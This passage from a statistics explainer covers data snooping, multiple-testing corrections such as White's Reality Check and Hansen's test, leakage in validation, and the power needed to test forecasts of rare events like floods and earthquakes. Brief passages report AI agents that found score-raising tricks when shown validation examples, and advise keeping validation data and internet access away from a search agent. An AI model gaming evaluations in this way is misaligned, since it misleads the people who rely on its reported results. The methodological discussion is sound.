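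The method accounts for overlap between rules because each shuffle moves the floods once for all of them. For example, a search might try only two rules, one with a threshold of 400 millimetres and one with 380, which raises the same ten alarms and one more. With 11 alarms, the second rule needs 7 hits for a p-value as small as 0.0012. Whenever it has 7, the first rule has at least 6, which already gives a p-value that small. The chance that at least one rule does this well on shuffled data therefore stays at 0.0012, while the Bonferroni correction would double it. If the second rule instead raised ten alarms in ten other years, the two rules could not both catch 6 of the 8 floods, and the chance would exactly double. Shuffling the floods separately for each rule would ignore the overlap.

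Step 6 has to count ties because many shuffled records will match the real score exactly. If the 200 rules were independent and raised 10 alarms each, a program that counted only the shuffled records with better scores would report a p-value of 0.009 instead of 0.22, so a result that clearly fails the test would look like a discovery.

### White's Reality Check

Economists have the same problem with forecasting models and trading rules, and White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, gave them a general test. It compares every rule with a benchmark. For a trading rule this might be holding cash, and for the flood rule it might be the simple rule that predicts a flood after every flood. Let f(k,t) be the score of rule k in period t minus the benchmark's score in that period, and let f̄(k) be its average over n periods. The null hypothesis is that even the best rule has no true advantage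 over the benchmark:

max over k of E[f(k)] ≤ 0

The test statistic is the largest observed advantage, scaled by the length of the record:

V = max over k of √n × f̄(k)

There is no convenient formula for how V varies by luck when thousands of rules are correlated. White therefore draws new samples of periods from the record and calculates, for each one,

V* = max over k of √n × (f̄*(k) − f̄(k))

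where f̄*(k) is the rule's average in the new sample. Subtracting f̄(k) removes the signal, because it puts every rule exactly level with the benchmark and leaves only the luck of the draw. The p-value is the share of the V* values that are at least as large as V.

White draws the samples with the stationary bootstrap of Politis and Romano, which resamples blocks of random length. It starts on a random day. At each step, it jumps to a new random day with probability q and otherwise takes the next day, going back to the first day if it has reached the last. It stops when it has n days. The blocks average 1/q days, so q = 0.1 gives blocks of about ten days. The scores of all the rules for a given day stay together, which preserves the rules' overlap.

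White also proved that, under certain conditions, the models do not have to be refitted on each new sample, which saves a lot of computing. The proof holds as the record grows long, so the method suits thousands of trading days better than a 40-year record with 8 floods, where shuffling is safer.

White tried this method on daily changes in the S&P 500. The search covered every combination of three from 29 indicators based on past prices, or 3,654 models, and the benchmark always forecast the average past change. Over 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994, the best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for the benchmark. The best model's p-value was 0.0036 when the search was ignored and 0.204 after allowing for it. Searching the 3,654 models raised the p-value about as much as searching 63 independent models would have. A Bonferroni correction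 would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654, giving an uninformative p-value of 1.

A later researcher can extend such a search without knowing which models came before, using only V, the list of V* values, the benchmark and the same resampled days. A new model that raises V usually lowers the p-value, while one that doesn't raise V leaves the p-value unchanged or increases it.

### Why bad rules weaken the test

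White's subtraction treats a very bad rule as if it were as good as the benchmark. Suppose a good rule has a scaled average of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its p-value alone is 0.006. The analyst then adds an independent, erratic rule with a scaled average of −15 and a standard deviation of 5. V is still 2.5, but in the new samples the subtraction centers the erratic rule on zero, so it exceeds 2.5 by luck 31% of the time. Adding this useless rule raises the p-value from 0.006 to 0.31.

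Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, fixes this. It divides each rule's average by its standard error, so erratic rules no longer dominate the maximum. In the example, this alone lowers the p-value to 0.012. The test also keeps the poor average of any rule that did much worse than the benchmark, instead of raising it to zero. The cut-off is √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below the benchmark, or about 2 for 1,000 periods. The erratic rule is 3 standard errors below, so it now rarely produces the maximum, and the p-value returns to 0.006.

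The Reality Check and Hansen's test both assess whether at least one rule beats the benchmark. Also in 2005, Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published a stepwise method that identifies which rules do. It accepts every rule whose performance is above the value that the resampled maximum exceeds 5% of the time. It then removes the accepted rules and recalculates the maximum for the rest, which lowers the threshold, and repeats this until no further rule passes. The family-wise error rate stays at about 5%, for the same reason as in Holm's method. Romano and Wolf also recommend dividing each rule's performance by its standard error to deal with erratic rules. Their method keeps hopeless rules in the comparison, however, so it does not fully replace Hansen's repair.

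The six rules that the analyst wrote down in advance show the gain from working in steps on shuffled floods. The sea-temperature rule had a p-value of 0.0095. In a shuffled record, the chance that any of the six does as well is at most 2.4%, whereas the Bonferroni bound is 5.7%. The 2.4% is lower because hits are whole numbers, which limits the p-values a rule can have. A rule with 10 alarms, for example, can have a p-value of 0.0012 or 0.0145 but nothing in between, so its chance of a p-value of 0.0095 or less is only 0.0012, while the Bonferroni bound uses 0.0095.

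The rainfall, snow and sea-temperature rules therefore pass in the first step. If the three remaining rules raise their alarms in different years, the chance that any of them matches the soil-moisture rule's 0.0245 is 5.4%, so the soil-moisture rule narrowly fails. If the river-level and air-pressure rules raised identical alarms, the chance would be at most 3.9% and the soil-moisture rule would pass.

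### 7,846 trading rules

Technical trading rules turn past prices into signals to buy or sell. In 1992 Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron reported that 26 such rules had all beaten holding cash on the Dow Jones index between 1897 and 1986. But traders had been trying rules for a century and had probably forgotten the ones that failed. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1999), Sullivan, Timmermann and White therefore applied the Reality Check to a set of 7,846 rules of the kinds traders had used.

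| Market and period | Best rule's return per year | p-value, rule alone | p-value after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The correction changed the conclusion in the two later samples. The best rule for the Dow Jones after 1986 looks excellent when tested alone, but it made only six trades in ten years, and a search through 7,846 worthless rules would often find one as good. The adjusted p-value does not always rise as the search grows, however. For 1915–1938, the best rule found early in the search had an adjusted p-value of 0.01, which rose to 0.097 as the search reached 500 rules. The search then found a better rule, and the p-value fell below 0.002.

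In the 1897–1986 data, the best rule buys when the price is above its five-day average and sells when it is below. It remains clearly significant after the correction. Sullivan and colleagues then tested this rule on the next ten years, when it earned 2.8% a year with a p-value of 0.32. They also tested a strategy that each day followed the rule that had earned the most so far. It earned 14.9% a year over the century but only 2.8% a year in the last decade, and it lost money on the futures.

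A rule can pass a fair correction for the search and still be useless afterwards. Markets may have changed, but there are also signs that the early profits were never available. The five-day rule made 6,310 trades in a century and earned 0.27% on each, and Sullivan and colleagues thought that trading had probably cost more than that in the early years. Some closing prices may also have been out of date. When each trade was made a day later, the best rule's return over the century fell from 17.2% to 7.8%. Its advantage was still significant, but the best return per unit of risk was not (p = 0.26). Bajgrowicz and Scaillet later re-examined the same 7,846 rules and found that even low trading costs eliminated the early profits. Resampling cannot detect this problem because it takes the recorded prices as given.

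In 2001 the same three researchers published a study of calendar effects, such as the claim that shares do worse on Mondays. Individual calendar rules had extremely small p-values on a century of prices, but the best one was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for the full set of rules from which it might have been chosen.

### A simulation with known answers

Nobody knows which rules are worthless on real prices, so *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), a paper on forecasting software, tested several ways of declaring success on artificial data where the answer is known. In half of the data sets, the target was a random walk, a series that changes by an unpredictable amount each month, so no forecast beats repeating the latest value. In the others, a predictor accounted for 5% of the variation in the monthly changes (a weak signal) or 30% (a strong one). Each data set had 300 months.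 The software trained ten models and compared their forecasts for the last 60 months with the benchmark of repeating the latest value.

| How the analyst declares success | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, predictors also random walks | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models on the test months beats the benchmark | 32% | 32% | 49% | 87% |
| One model, chosen before the test months, beats the benchmark | 25% | 21% | 41% | 81% |
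| The chosen model also passes a significance test | 0% | 1% | 5% | 36% |
| Hansen's test on all ten models | 1% | 5% | 9% | 43% |
| Reality Check on all ten models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers 100 data sets, so the shares are uncertain by up to 5 percentage points. An analyst who names the best of the ten models declares a false success in about a third of the random-walk data sets. Hansen's test keeps false successes at 5% or below, but it misses the strong signal more than half the time and detects the weak one only 9% of the time. With 60 test months, a model that fails the test may well have a real advantage that the data have not shown.

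The Reality Check never gave a positive result, even with the strong signal. Gogas attributes this to poor models among the ten. The two tests also differ on real data. For 59 monthly economic series, some model beat the benchmark one month ahead in 47% of the series by Hansen's test and in 20% by the Reality Check. At twelve months ahead, the figures were 29% and 3%. Some of the extra successes under Hansen's test may be false, since the truth is unknown for these series, but the simulation suggests that most are real.

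In forecasts of US unemployment a year ahead, one of the ten models had a 19% lower error than the benchmark on data from 2010 to 2025. A paper reporting only that model could have presented the improvement as a finding. For all ten models together, Hansen's test gave a p-value of 0.12 and the Reality Check gave 0.66.

The simulation also exposed an error in the software. When no model beat the benchmark, Hansen's statistic was zero and the p-value should have been 1. The program counted only resampled values above zero, not those equal to it, and reported a p-value close to 0. As a result, it reported success in 22% of one kind of random-walk data and 32% of the other. Gogas had earlier checked the program against standard packages, but only in cases where some model beat the benchmark, so those checks missed the error.

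### Rerunning a whole machine-learning workflow

The Reality Check requires a list of the rules and their scores. Machine learning users often have no such list, because the program chooses predictors, adjusts settings and discards models as it goes. Nikolopoulos proposes running the whole workflow, from raw data to final trades, on artificial markets where returns are unpredictable. The simplest version tests K random trading strategies on ten years of noise, picks the one whose score is furthest from zero, and tracks its performance on later data.

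| Strategies tried | Average best score on the data searched, in standard deviations | Share of winners above 1.96 | Average score of the same strategy on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 5.3% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 100% | 0.80 |

The scores are absolute values, so a single worthless strategy scores about 0.8 on average. The winning strategy's score on the searched data grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of K, the number of strategies searched, while its score on later data stays at the level expected by chance.

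Adjusting one model's settings is a search too. Nikolopoulos tuned a popular method based on decision trees on noise, trying 400 combinations of settings. The correlation formula counted these as fewer than three independent tries, yet the best combination looked significant in 88% of runs on the data searched and in 4.7% on later data. Turning scores into alarms also enlarges the search. When 1,000 strategies had forecasts with correlations of 0.9, the best scored 1.82 on average. It scored 2.63 if each strategy traded only when its forecast crossed a high threshold, because few days crossed it and the strategies no longer traded on the same days. The same could happen to two similar measures of rainfall if only a handful of years exceed the flood rule's threshold.

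The full audit uses five artificial markets. One is pure noise, two have calm and turbulent spells, and one has a common factor that moves all returns. In the fifth, the price bounces between buyers' and sellers' quotes, creating a pattern that nobody could trade on. A workflow fails if its chosen strategy scores too well on later data in any of these markets, which would point to an error such as using information from the future. Nikolopoulos's definition sets the pass mark from repeated runs of the workflow itself, so if every run uses future information, the pass mark rises along with the score and the test can miss the error. A fixed mark, such as 1.96 standard deviations, avoids this.

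Running a workflow on data without a signal can also show which of its trading patterns appear even when there is nothing to learn. A neural network trained on the S&P 500 traded on 69% of calm days and 89% of turbulent ones, and its return after 2015 was no better than holding the index. On 30 artificial markets with an unpredictable direction, the same workflow traded on 69% of calm days and 79% of turbulent ones, so much of the difference between calm and turbulent days came from its fixed trading thresholds rather than a learned response to turbulence.

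The audit's main weakness for extreme events is its low power when signals are rare. Nikolopoulos simulated markets with real predictability that appeared only after large price moves. When the threshold was one standard deviation, the strongest signal passed a 5% test on later data in every run. When the threshold was three standard deviations, the same signal passed in 6.5% of runs, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. The later data covered about 1,000 days, which would normally include fewer than three moves that large.

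### Searches that no one can rerun

All these methods correct only for the part of the search that the analyst repeats. If the flood analyst also tried three definitions of a flood but reruns the 200 rules for only one of them, the p-value is too small, however many times the computer shuffles the record. Sullivan and colleagues note that their own correction covers only the kinds of rule they included. They left out rules that depend on a trader's judgement, and traders may have tried many of those.

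Other people's searches raise the same difficulty. Sullivan and colleagues included everything they guessed traders might have tried over a century. A flood analyst who took the idea of autumn rainfall from a published study could add to the search the other predictors that such studies usually consider. The p-value depends on which predictors the analyst guesses were tried, so the analyst should publish the list with it.

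If an analyst found the rule by looking at graphs, there is no program to rerun, but a person can sometimes repeat the search. In a test that statisticians call a lineup, a colleague hides the real record among 19 shuffled ones and asks someone to pick the record in which rainfall seems to predict floods best. If there is no signal, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real record, so picking it is significant at the 5% level. The person choosing must never have seen the real data, which rules out the analyst.

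## Keeping the validation sample apart from the search

A validation sample consists of data that played no part in choosing the rule. A single test on it needs no correction for the search, even if no one can rerun the search or knows how large it was.

Suppose the town's archivist finds rainfall and river records for the 20 years before the analyst's record begins. The town flooded in 4 of those years, and the flood rule, applied unchanged, raises 5 alarms and scores 3 hits. Five years drawn at random from the 20 would include at least 3 flood years with probability 496 ÷ 15,504, or 0.032. The analyst can report that p-value without correcting for the search. The search chose among 200 rules, but the archive years had no influence on the choice, so if the chosen rule is worthless, its chance of scoring at least 3 hits is still 3.2%. Gogas gives the same reason for testing only one model,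 selected on earlier data, against the benchmark. If the analyst had instead tried 200 independent worthless rules on the archive years, with 5 alarms each, at least one would have scored 3 or more hits with probability 99.8%.

The argument fails if any information from the validation sample influenced the search. Machine learning researchers call this leakage, and it often happens unintentionally.

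### Choosing predictors before cross-validating

Many records are too short to set years aside for testing, so forecasters often use cross-validation, which uses every year for both fitting and testing. In the simplest version, which Tippett describes in *Pitfalls of statistical forecasting*, the forecaster leaves out the first year, fits the model to the others and forecasts the missing year, then repeats this for each remaining year. Another version leaves out several consecutive years at a time and forecasts the middle one. The model that forecasts a year is never fitted to that year, so the errors should resemble those on new data.

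Cross-validation does not keep the validation sample apart from the search if the forecaster used the whole record to choose the predictors. The flood rule is an extreme example. Its predictor, threshold and window are already fixed, so there is nothing to refit when a year is left out, and cross-validation returns the same 6 hits and 4 false alarms. Fitted models have nearly the same problem, because the forecaster chose the predictor for its match to all 40 years, and dropping one year barely changes that match.

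DelSole built two predictors of Indian monsoon rainfall from maps showing where ocean temperatures had correlated with it between 1950 and 1989. The predictors accounted for 74% of the variation in rainfall in those years. The model also looked good under cross-validation, but DelSole had made the maps using every year that the cross-validation later left out. The model's forecasts for 1990–2006, which DelSole had withheld, had a correlation of −0.12 with the rainfall.

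Random numbers can pass the same test. DelSole and Shukla criticised the Indian Meteorological Department's rainfall forecasts on these grounds in *Artificial Skill due to Predictor Screening* (2009). In DelSole's lecture, the department's predictors did about as well under cross-validation for 1981–2004 as the best 6 of 200 series of random numbers. In an example from Tippett, a forecaster takes 40 runs of a climate model, keeps those that matched the observations best, combines them, keeps the best combinations and then cross-validates. The forecasts have a correlation of 0.84 with the observations. When Tippett repeated the procedure 1,000 times on random numbers, the average correlation was 0.8.

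The selection of predictors should be repeated each time data are left out, using only the remaining rows. Gogas measured the difference this makes on 80 rows of data with 120 predictors of pure noise. The measure was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the software selected predictors once, on all the rows used for cross-validation, the AUC was 0.77. When it selected them afresh in each round, without the left-out rows, the AUC was 0.42, which is within the normal scatter around 0.5 for so few rows. Filling in missing values and trimming outliers on all the rows mattered less, changing the AUC by 0.03 or less.

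For the flood rule, this means rerunning all 200 rules on 39 years, applying the winner to the year left out, and repeating this for each of the 40 years. Different rounds may produce different winners, so the final score measures how well the search finds rules rather than the performance of the 400-millimetre rule.

### Overlap in time and space

Data can also leak between the two samples. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a neural network on 1,462 days of temperatures. Such a network learns from short, heavily overlapping sequences of consecutive days. If the researcher cuts the sequences before dividing the data into samples, some days end up in both. In ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the data at a time, this leak lowered the measured error from 2.89 to 2.30, or by 20.5%, at the longest lag tested. With a single split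 into earlier and later data, the difference was typically below 5%. The experiment covered one temperature series and one kind of network, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

A gap between the samples removes the overlap. Suppose the analyst forecasts at the end of every month whether the river will flood in the next 12 months, and the validation sample starts with the forecast issued in January of year 31. The forecasts issued from February to December of year 30 cover some of the same months as the validation forecasts. A flood in March of year 31 would therefore influence which rule the search selects and then count as a hit in the validation. To prevent this, the analyst has to drop those 11 forecasts. In general, a forecast h periods ahead needs a gap of h − 1 periods, and Gogas notes that users of the 4Cast Lab software have to set the gap themselves. A validation block in the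 middle of a record needs a gap on both sides.

When floods cluster, the gap between the learning and validation samples needs to be longer. In the clustered version of the town's record, floods came in years 29, 30 and 31. A split after year 30 would put the start of that wet spell in the learning sample and the end in the validation sample. The gap should be at least as long as a typical wet spell, and the analyst should estimate that length from the learning sample alone.

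Overlap in space is harder to avoid. An analyst might test the rule on the next town's river over the same 40 years, but the same storms fall on both towns. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared American rain gauges with others nearby, typically 39 km away. A typical gauge's daily record had a correlation of 0.63 with the best match among its five nearest neighbours. So a rule that fitted the first town's floods by luck would probably fit some of the second town's too.

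### Choosing the split after seeing the results

An analyst who never mixes the samples can still choose where to divide them. If the flood rule fails on the last 10 years but passes on the last 12, reporting only the second result is another search. Hansen and Timmermann (2011), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how this affects a common test of whether an extra predictor improves a forecast. When the predictor was worthless, trying every split between 10% and 90% of the record produced a significant result at the 5% level 14.8% of the time. With five extra predictors, the figure was nearly 22%.

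Trying hundreds of splits raises the error rate only threefold, to 14.8%, because the validation periods overlap. By the lucky-rule formula, about three independent tries would give the same error rate. To keep the error rate at 5%, a rule can be counted as better than chance only if its smallest p-value over all the splits is below 1.3%.

Late splits carry the greatest risk of a false success. Trying only splits between 80% and 90% of the way through the record gives a false success more than 10% of the time. Tests with late splits are also less likely to detect predictors that work. In one of Hansen and Timmermann's examples, a useful predictor passed 45% of the time when validation began a quarter of the way through the record, and 33% of the time when it began three-quarters of the way through. Researchers nevertheless tend to use long learning samples and short validation samples.

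Hansen and Timmermann tested whether the gap between the interest rates on safer and riskier company bonds helped to forecast American share returns between 1926 and 2008. Validation periods starting between the early 1950s and the early 1970s gave p-values consistently below 0.05–0.10, while earlier and later starts gave no significant evidence that it helped. The smallest p-value was 0.03, which rises above 0.10 after adjusting for the choice of split. Another predictor, the dividend yield, had a smallest p-value below 0.001 and remained significant after the same adjustment, though its success came almost entirely from the late 1990s onwards.

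They suggest that researchers always report the result for a split at the halfway point, alongside any other they prefer. Readers can easily check this, and the convention leaves researchers no choice about where to make that split. It helps only if the researcher would also have reported an unfavourable halfway result.

### Going back after a failure

Suppose the flood rule fails on the archive years. The analyst raises the threshold to 420 millimetres and tries again, then adds snow depth and tries a third time. Each version counts as another try in the lucky-rule formula, so if ten independent worthless versions are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

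Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tries is enough if the analyst learns only whether each rule passed or failed, and stops at the first pass. The tenth test can then be reached only after nine failures in a row, so only ten different tests could ever take place. If the analyst carries on after a pass to look for a better rule, the division is not enough, because each result affects which rule is tested next and the number of possible tests doubles with every result.

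| Tests on the same validation sample | Chance of a false pass at 5% each | Threshold if the analyst stops at the first pass | Threshold if every answer can change the next rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The last column divides 5% by 2^k − 1, the number of tests that k rounds of answers could lead to. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this kind of accounting for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test each version on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether the new version passed, and the method divides the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions. Neither threshold is valid if the analyst learns more than whether the rule passed. Someone who learns that the rule missed a particular flood after heavy snow can add a condition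 that catches it, and the archive years then become part of the learning sample.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found a way to give the analyst more information safely. The analyst submits a rule to a program, which compares its score on the learning sample with its score on the validation sample. If the two are close, the program returns the learning score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the validation score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold is also noisy, so the analyst cannot work out the exact validation score by submitting slightly different rules. Returning the learning score reveals very little about the validation sample, so the analyst can test a huge number of rules as long as few of them reduce the budget.

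A test of the method used 10,000 learning records and 10,000 validation records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a randomly assigned label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both samples, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Because the labels were random, the classifier's true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the validation sample when that sample was used in the ordinary way. The method, which adds noise to the validation results, prevented this error.

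This method suits large data sets better than flood records. The proof assumes independent records from an unchanging source, so it does not cover runs of wet years. With the constants in the published theorem, answering ten questions to within ten percentage points would take about a million records. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use, and 10,000 records were enough in their experiment. But noise large enough to hide one flood in a sample of four would also hide the rule's skill.

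In practice, reusing a validation sample often does less harm than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies that built fresh test sets for well-known machine learning benchmarks. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but the models that had improved on the old sets had mostly improved on the new ones too. But the paper also shows that AI agents that could see individual validation examples, and were told to raise the validation score aggressively, found tricks that stopped working without access to those examples. An analyst with four floods in the validation sample is in a situation closer to that of those agents than to that of the benchmark users.

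### Knowing how the past turned out

The analyst may remember the archive years even if the search excludes them. Someone who grew up in the town may have chosen autumn rainfall because the famous floods followed wet autumns. Holding back those flood years then doesn't provide an independent test. The crash roulette had this problem, since three of its five hits were on crashes that the researchers had already studied.

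The choice of test cases can also give answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a company that shuts down in 2024. Someone who later writes test questions from news reports will find few articles about the company's 2025 results and will probably ask nothing about them. A question about a company's 2025 results is therefore a hint that the company survived. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked at the time of the test.

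Language models have read about much of the past, and telling them to forget it does not work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, with and without an instruction to use only what was known before January 2023. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions settled before their training data ended than on those settled afterwards. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall, ranging from 33% on politics and geopolitics to 91% on business. Checking the models' written reasoning did not help, because about 98% of it contained no reference to later events.

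The remaining 52% reflects more than memorised answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, so none could have seen an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, because information from the months just before a model's cutoff goes out of date. Comparing results before and after the cutoff cannot separate this effect from memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had looked suspicious. However, a forecast that is supposed to date from January 2023 should use neither memorised answers nor any other information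 from after that date.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can make a forecast look much better. Suppose a forecaster with no such memory gives a 40% chance to a flood that then happens, for a squared error of 0.6², or 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls to 0.09, a reduction of three-quarters. In general, moving a fraction w of the way to the true answer removes a fraction 1 − (1 − w)² of the squared error.

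One remedy is to use a model that could not have read about the outcome. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each year on text from before that year's end, then uses each model to score the next year's headlines and forecast share prices. Training these models is much more expensive than writing an instruction.

Models trained on numbers may leak much less. Yang and colleagues studied Chronos, a family of general-purpose forecasting models that had trained on records from certain American rain gauges. They checked 299 stretches of rainfall against the training files value by value, then compared them with stretches from nearby gauges missing from the files. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, they found that any advantage from having seen a gauge was below about 5–6% of the models' error measure. Planting copies of a record in the training data had a detectable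 effect only after 8 to 80 repetitions, depending on the model, and one family showed no effect even after 320. In ordinary training, Chronos sees each day of these records about once. The gauge comparison covers only daily rainfall and one family of models, and both groups of gauges may have benefited from the models' general knowledge of American weather. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that a test period is reliable only if it comes after all the training data end.

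### Two forecasts of the Indian monsoon

It can be hard to tell how much a leak matters in real cases. *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction* (Bürger, 2019) examined two methods of forecasting when the monsoon will arrive in India.

The Indian Meteorological Department used nine measurements of the atmosphere and the surface to forecast when the monsoon would reach the south-western state of Kerala. For each year from 1997 to 2007, it fitted an equation to the previous 22 years and forecast the date. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual dates. Every equation used only earlier years, but the department had chosen the nine predictors from an unknown number of candidates by their correlations with the arrival date over 1975–2000. It had therefore used data from four of the 11 test years to choose the predictors.

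Bürger thinks the overlap probably inflated the score but is small enough for the true skill to be roughly as reported. That is a fair judgement, though nobody can confirm it from these data. Scoring only 2001–2007 would avoid the overlap, but even a correlation of 0.78 over seven years is compatible with true values from about 0.07 to 0.97.

The other method, by Stolbova and colleagues, extrapolates a temperature trend in northern Pakistan to forecast when the monsoon will reach the Eastern Ghats, a mountain range in eastern India. Their original paper tested the method on the same years that had shaped it. After criticism, they published a correction that fitted the method to 1965–2004 and tested it on 2005–2015, with a correlation of 0.62. Bürger objects that they could have split the record elsewhere and gave no good reason for splitting it there. The split falls 78% of the way through,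 close to the range where Hansen and Timmermann found false successes most likely. Stolbova and colleagues did not supply their data, so Bürger read the values off published graphs. The correlation was 0.28 for 1965–2015, and 0.24 for 1965–2007 when the comparison used the department's arrival dates.

A simpler comparison is more damaging, because forecasting the same average date every year came within seven days of the actual date in 75% of years, while the method did so in 73%. Bürger also objects to the seven-day tolerance, but it is not a problem as long as it applies to both forecasts.

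*Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) reports that the method has correctly predicted the monsoon's arrival and withdrawal every year since 2016. This record is better evidence than the 2005–2015 test because the years are new. But by 2020 it covered only four full seasons, and a fixed date with a 75% success rate would get four arrivals in a row right about 32% of the time.

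### Running the test

An analyst starting a new search can avoid all these leaks by doing things in a fixed order.

1. Freeze the rule. Write down the predictor, threshold, time window, data source and definition of a flood, in enough detail for a colleague to run the rule without asking questions. If software or an AI agent carries out the search, keep the validation sample out of its reach. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a search for forecasting rules in which the researchers assembled the validation data, for 2017–2025, only after the agent had finished. The paper also suggests cutting off the agent's internet access, since an agent could download the missing years itself.
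2. Fix the score and the null hypothesis. For the flood rule, the score could be the number of hits given the number of alarms, and the opponent could be a draw from a hat or the rule that predicts a flood after every flood. Choose the significance level and the split point now, and check that the validation sample has enough floods for a good rule to pass.
3. Leave a gap that is at least as long as the forecast's reach and any run of wet years. Years in the gap belong to neither sample.
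4. Run the test once and report the result, whatever it is. If the rule fails, the validation years can join the learning sample for the next search, but the next rule needs a new validation sample. Few towns have a second archive, so that usually means waiting for new floods.

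## How many extreme events a validation sample needs

The flood rule passed its test on the archive years, but a good rule could easily have failed. It caught 3 of the 4 floods with 5 alarms in 20 years, for a p-value of 0.03. Two hits would have given 0.25, a clear failure. The rule's true prediction rate is probably below the 75% that led the search to pick it. Suppose it really catches half of all floods with a quarter of the years under alarm, a probability gain of 2. Each of the 4 floods then has an even chance of being caught, and 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes contain three or more hits, so this useful rule would pass only 31% of the time.

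That 31% is the power of the test, the probability that it detects a rule that really works. The 5% significance level limits how often a worthless rule passes, but not how often a good one fails. Here the good rule fails 69% of the time and a worthless one 97% of the time, so a failure is only weak evidence against a rule. Low power also exaggerates the gain of rules that pass. A rule that catches half of all floods passes this test only when it happens to catch three or four. In those cases it averages 3.2 hits and appears to have a gain of 3.2 instead of 2.

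### Counting events instead of years

Using daily data from the same 20 years would not help, because the roughly 7,300 days would still include only 4 floods. If alarms covered a quarter of the days, the binomial calculation would still give three hits a p-value of 0.051. The days without floods help determine the alarm fraction, but they add no hits or misses.

The table shows how power grows if floods keep coming once in five years and the rule keeps raising alarms in a quarter of the years.

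| Floods | Years of record | Hits needed for p below 5% | Power if the rule catches half | Power if it catches three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 31% | 74% |
| 8 | 40 | 5 | 36% | 89% |
| 12 | 60 | 6 | 61% | 99% |
| 16 | 80 | 8 | 60% | 99% |
| 24 | 120 | 10 | 85% | nearly 100% |

Power rises unevenly because the number of hits must be whole. Going from 4 floods to 8 adds little, since requiring five hits in eight is a stricter standard than requiring three in four. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which would take about a century for this rule.

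For larger samples, a formula gives the approximate number of events n that a 5% test needs for 80% power:

n ≈ [(1.64 √(f(1 − f)) + 0.84 √(r(1 − r))) ÷ (r − f)]²

where f is the alarm fraction and r is the true prediction rate. For f = 25% and r = 50%, it gives about 21 events. The gain alone does not determine the answer. A rule that also has a gain of 2 but keeps only 10% of the time under alarm catches 20% of events, and the test needs about 70 of them. With a gain of 4 at the same alarm fraction, about 9 are enough. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of r − f, so a rule with half the lead over guessing needs about four times as many events.

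Most proposed earthquake precursors have small gains. Nakatani (2020), in *Evaluation of Phenomena Preceding Earthquakes and Earthquake Predictability*, put the gains of all precursors not explained by aftershocks below 20. Nakatani and Kawakata (2025), in *地震（中短期予測）*, a summary of five years of Japanese research on earthquake forecasting, describe several precursors with gains of about 1.7 to 4.

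Large earthquakes are also rare, so tests of them often have little power. After the Japanese earthquake of 2011, researchers debated whether the world's largest earthquakes cluster in time, and usually tested this against a model of independent earthquakes. In *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, Dimer de Oliveira (2012) applied such tests to an artificial series built to contain clusters. He concluded that large earthquakes are too few and the catalogues too short for the tests to give a definite answer. A test that finds no clustering therefore does not show that there is none.

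A long record does not guarantee power either. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) compared forecasts for Italy with past earthquakes over periods from 5 to 57 years. The test of how many earthquakes each forecast predicted at each size rejected none of the forecasts, even over 57 years. These predictions were so similar that the data could hardly distinguish between them.

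### Does quiet precede large earthquakes?

Seismologists have suspected for decades that small and moderate earthquakes become rarer in a region for some years before a large one. In 2021 Katsumata and Nakatani tested this idea in the northwestern Pacific, from Kamchatka along the Kurile Islands and Japan to the Izu-Bonin Islands. After removing aftershocks, they laid a fine grid over the region and, for each point, found the six nearest earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the previous 15 years. If the latest of the six was old enough, they counted the point as quiet. Their forecasting rule was to declare an alarm within a set distance of each quiet point for a set number of years.

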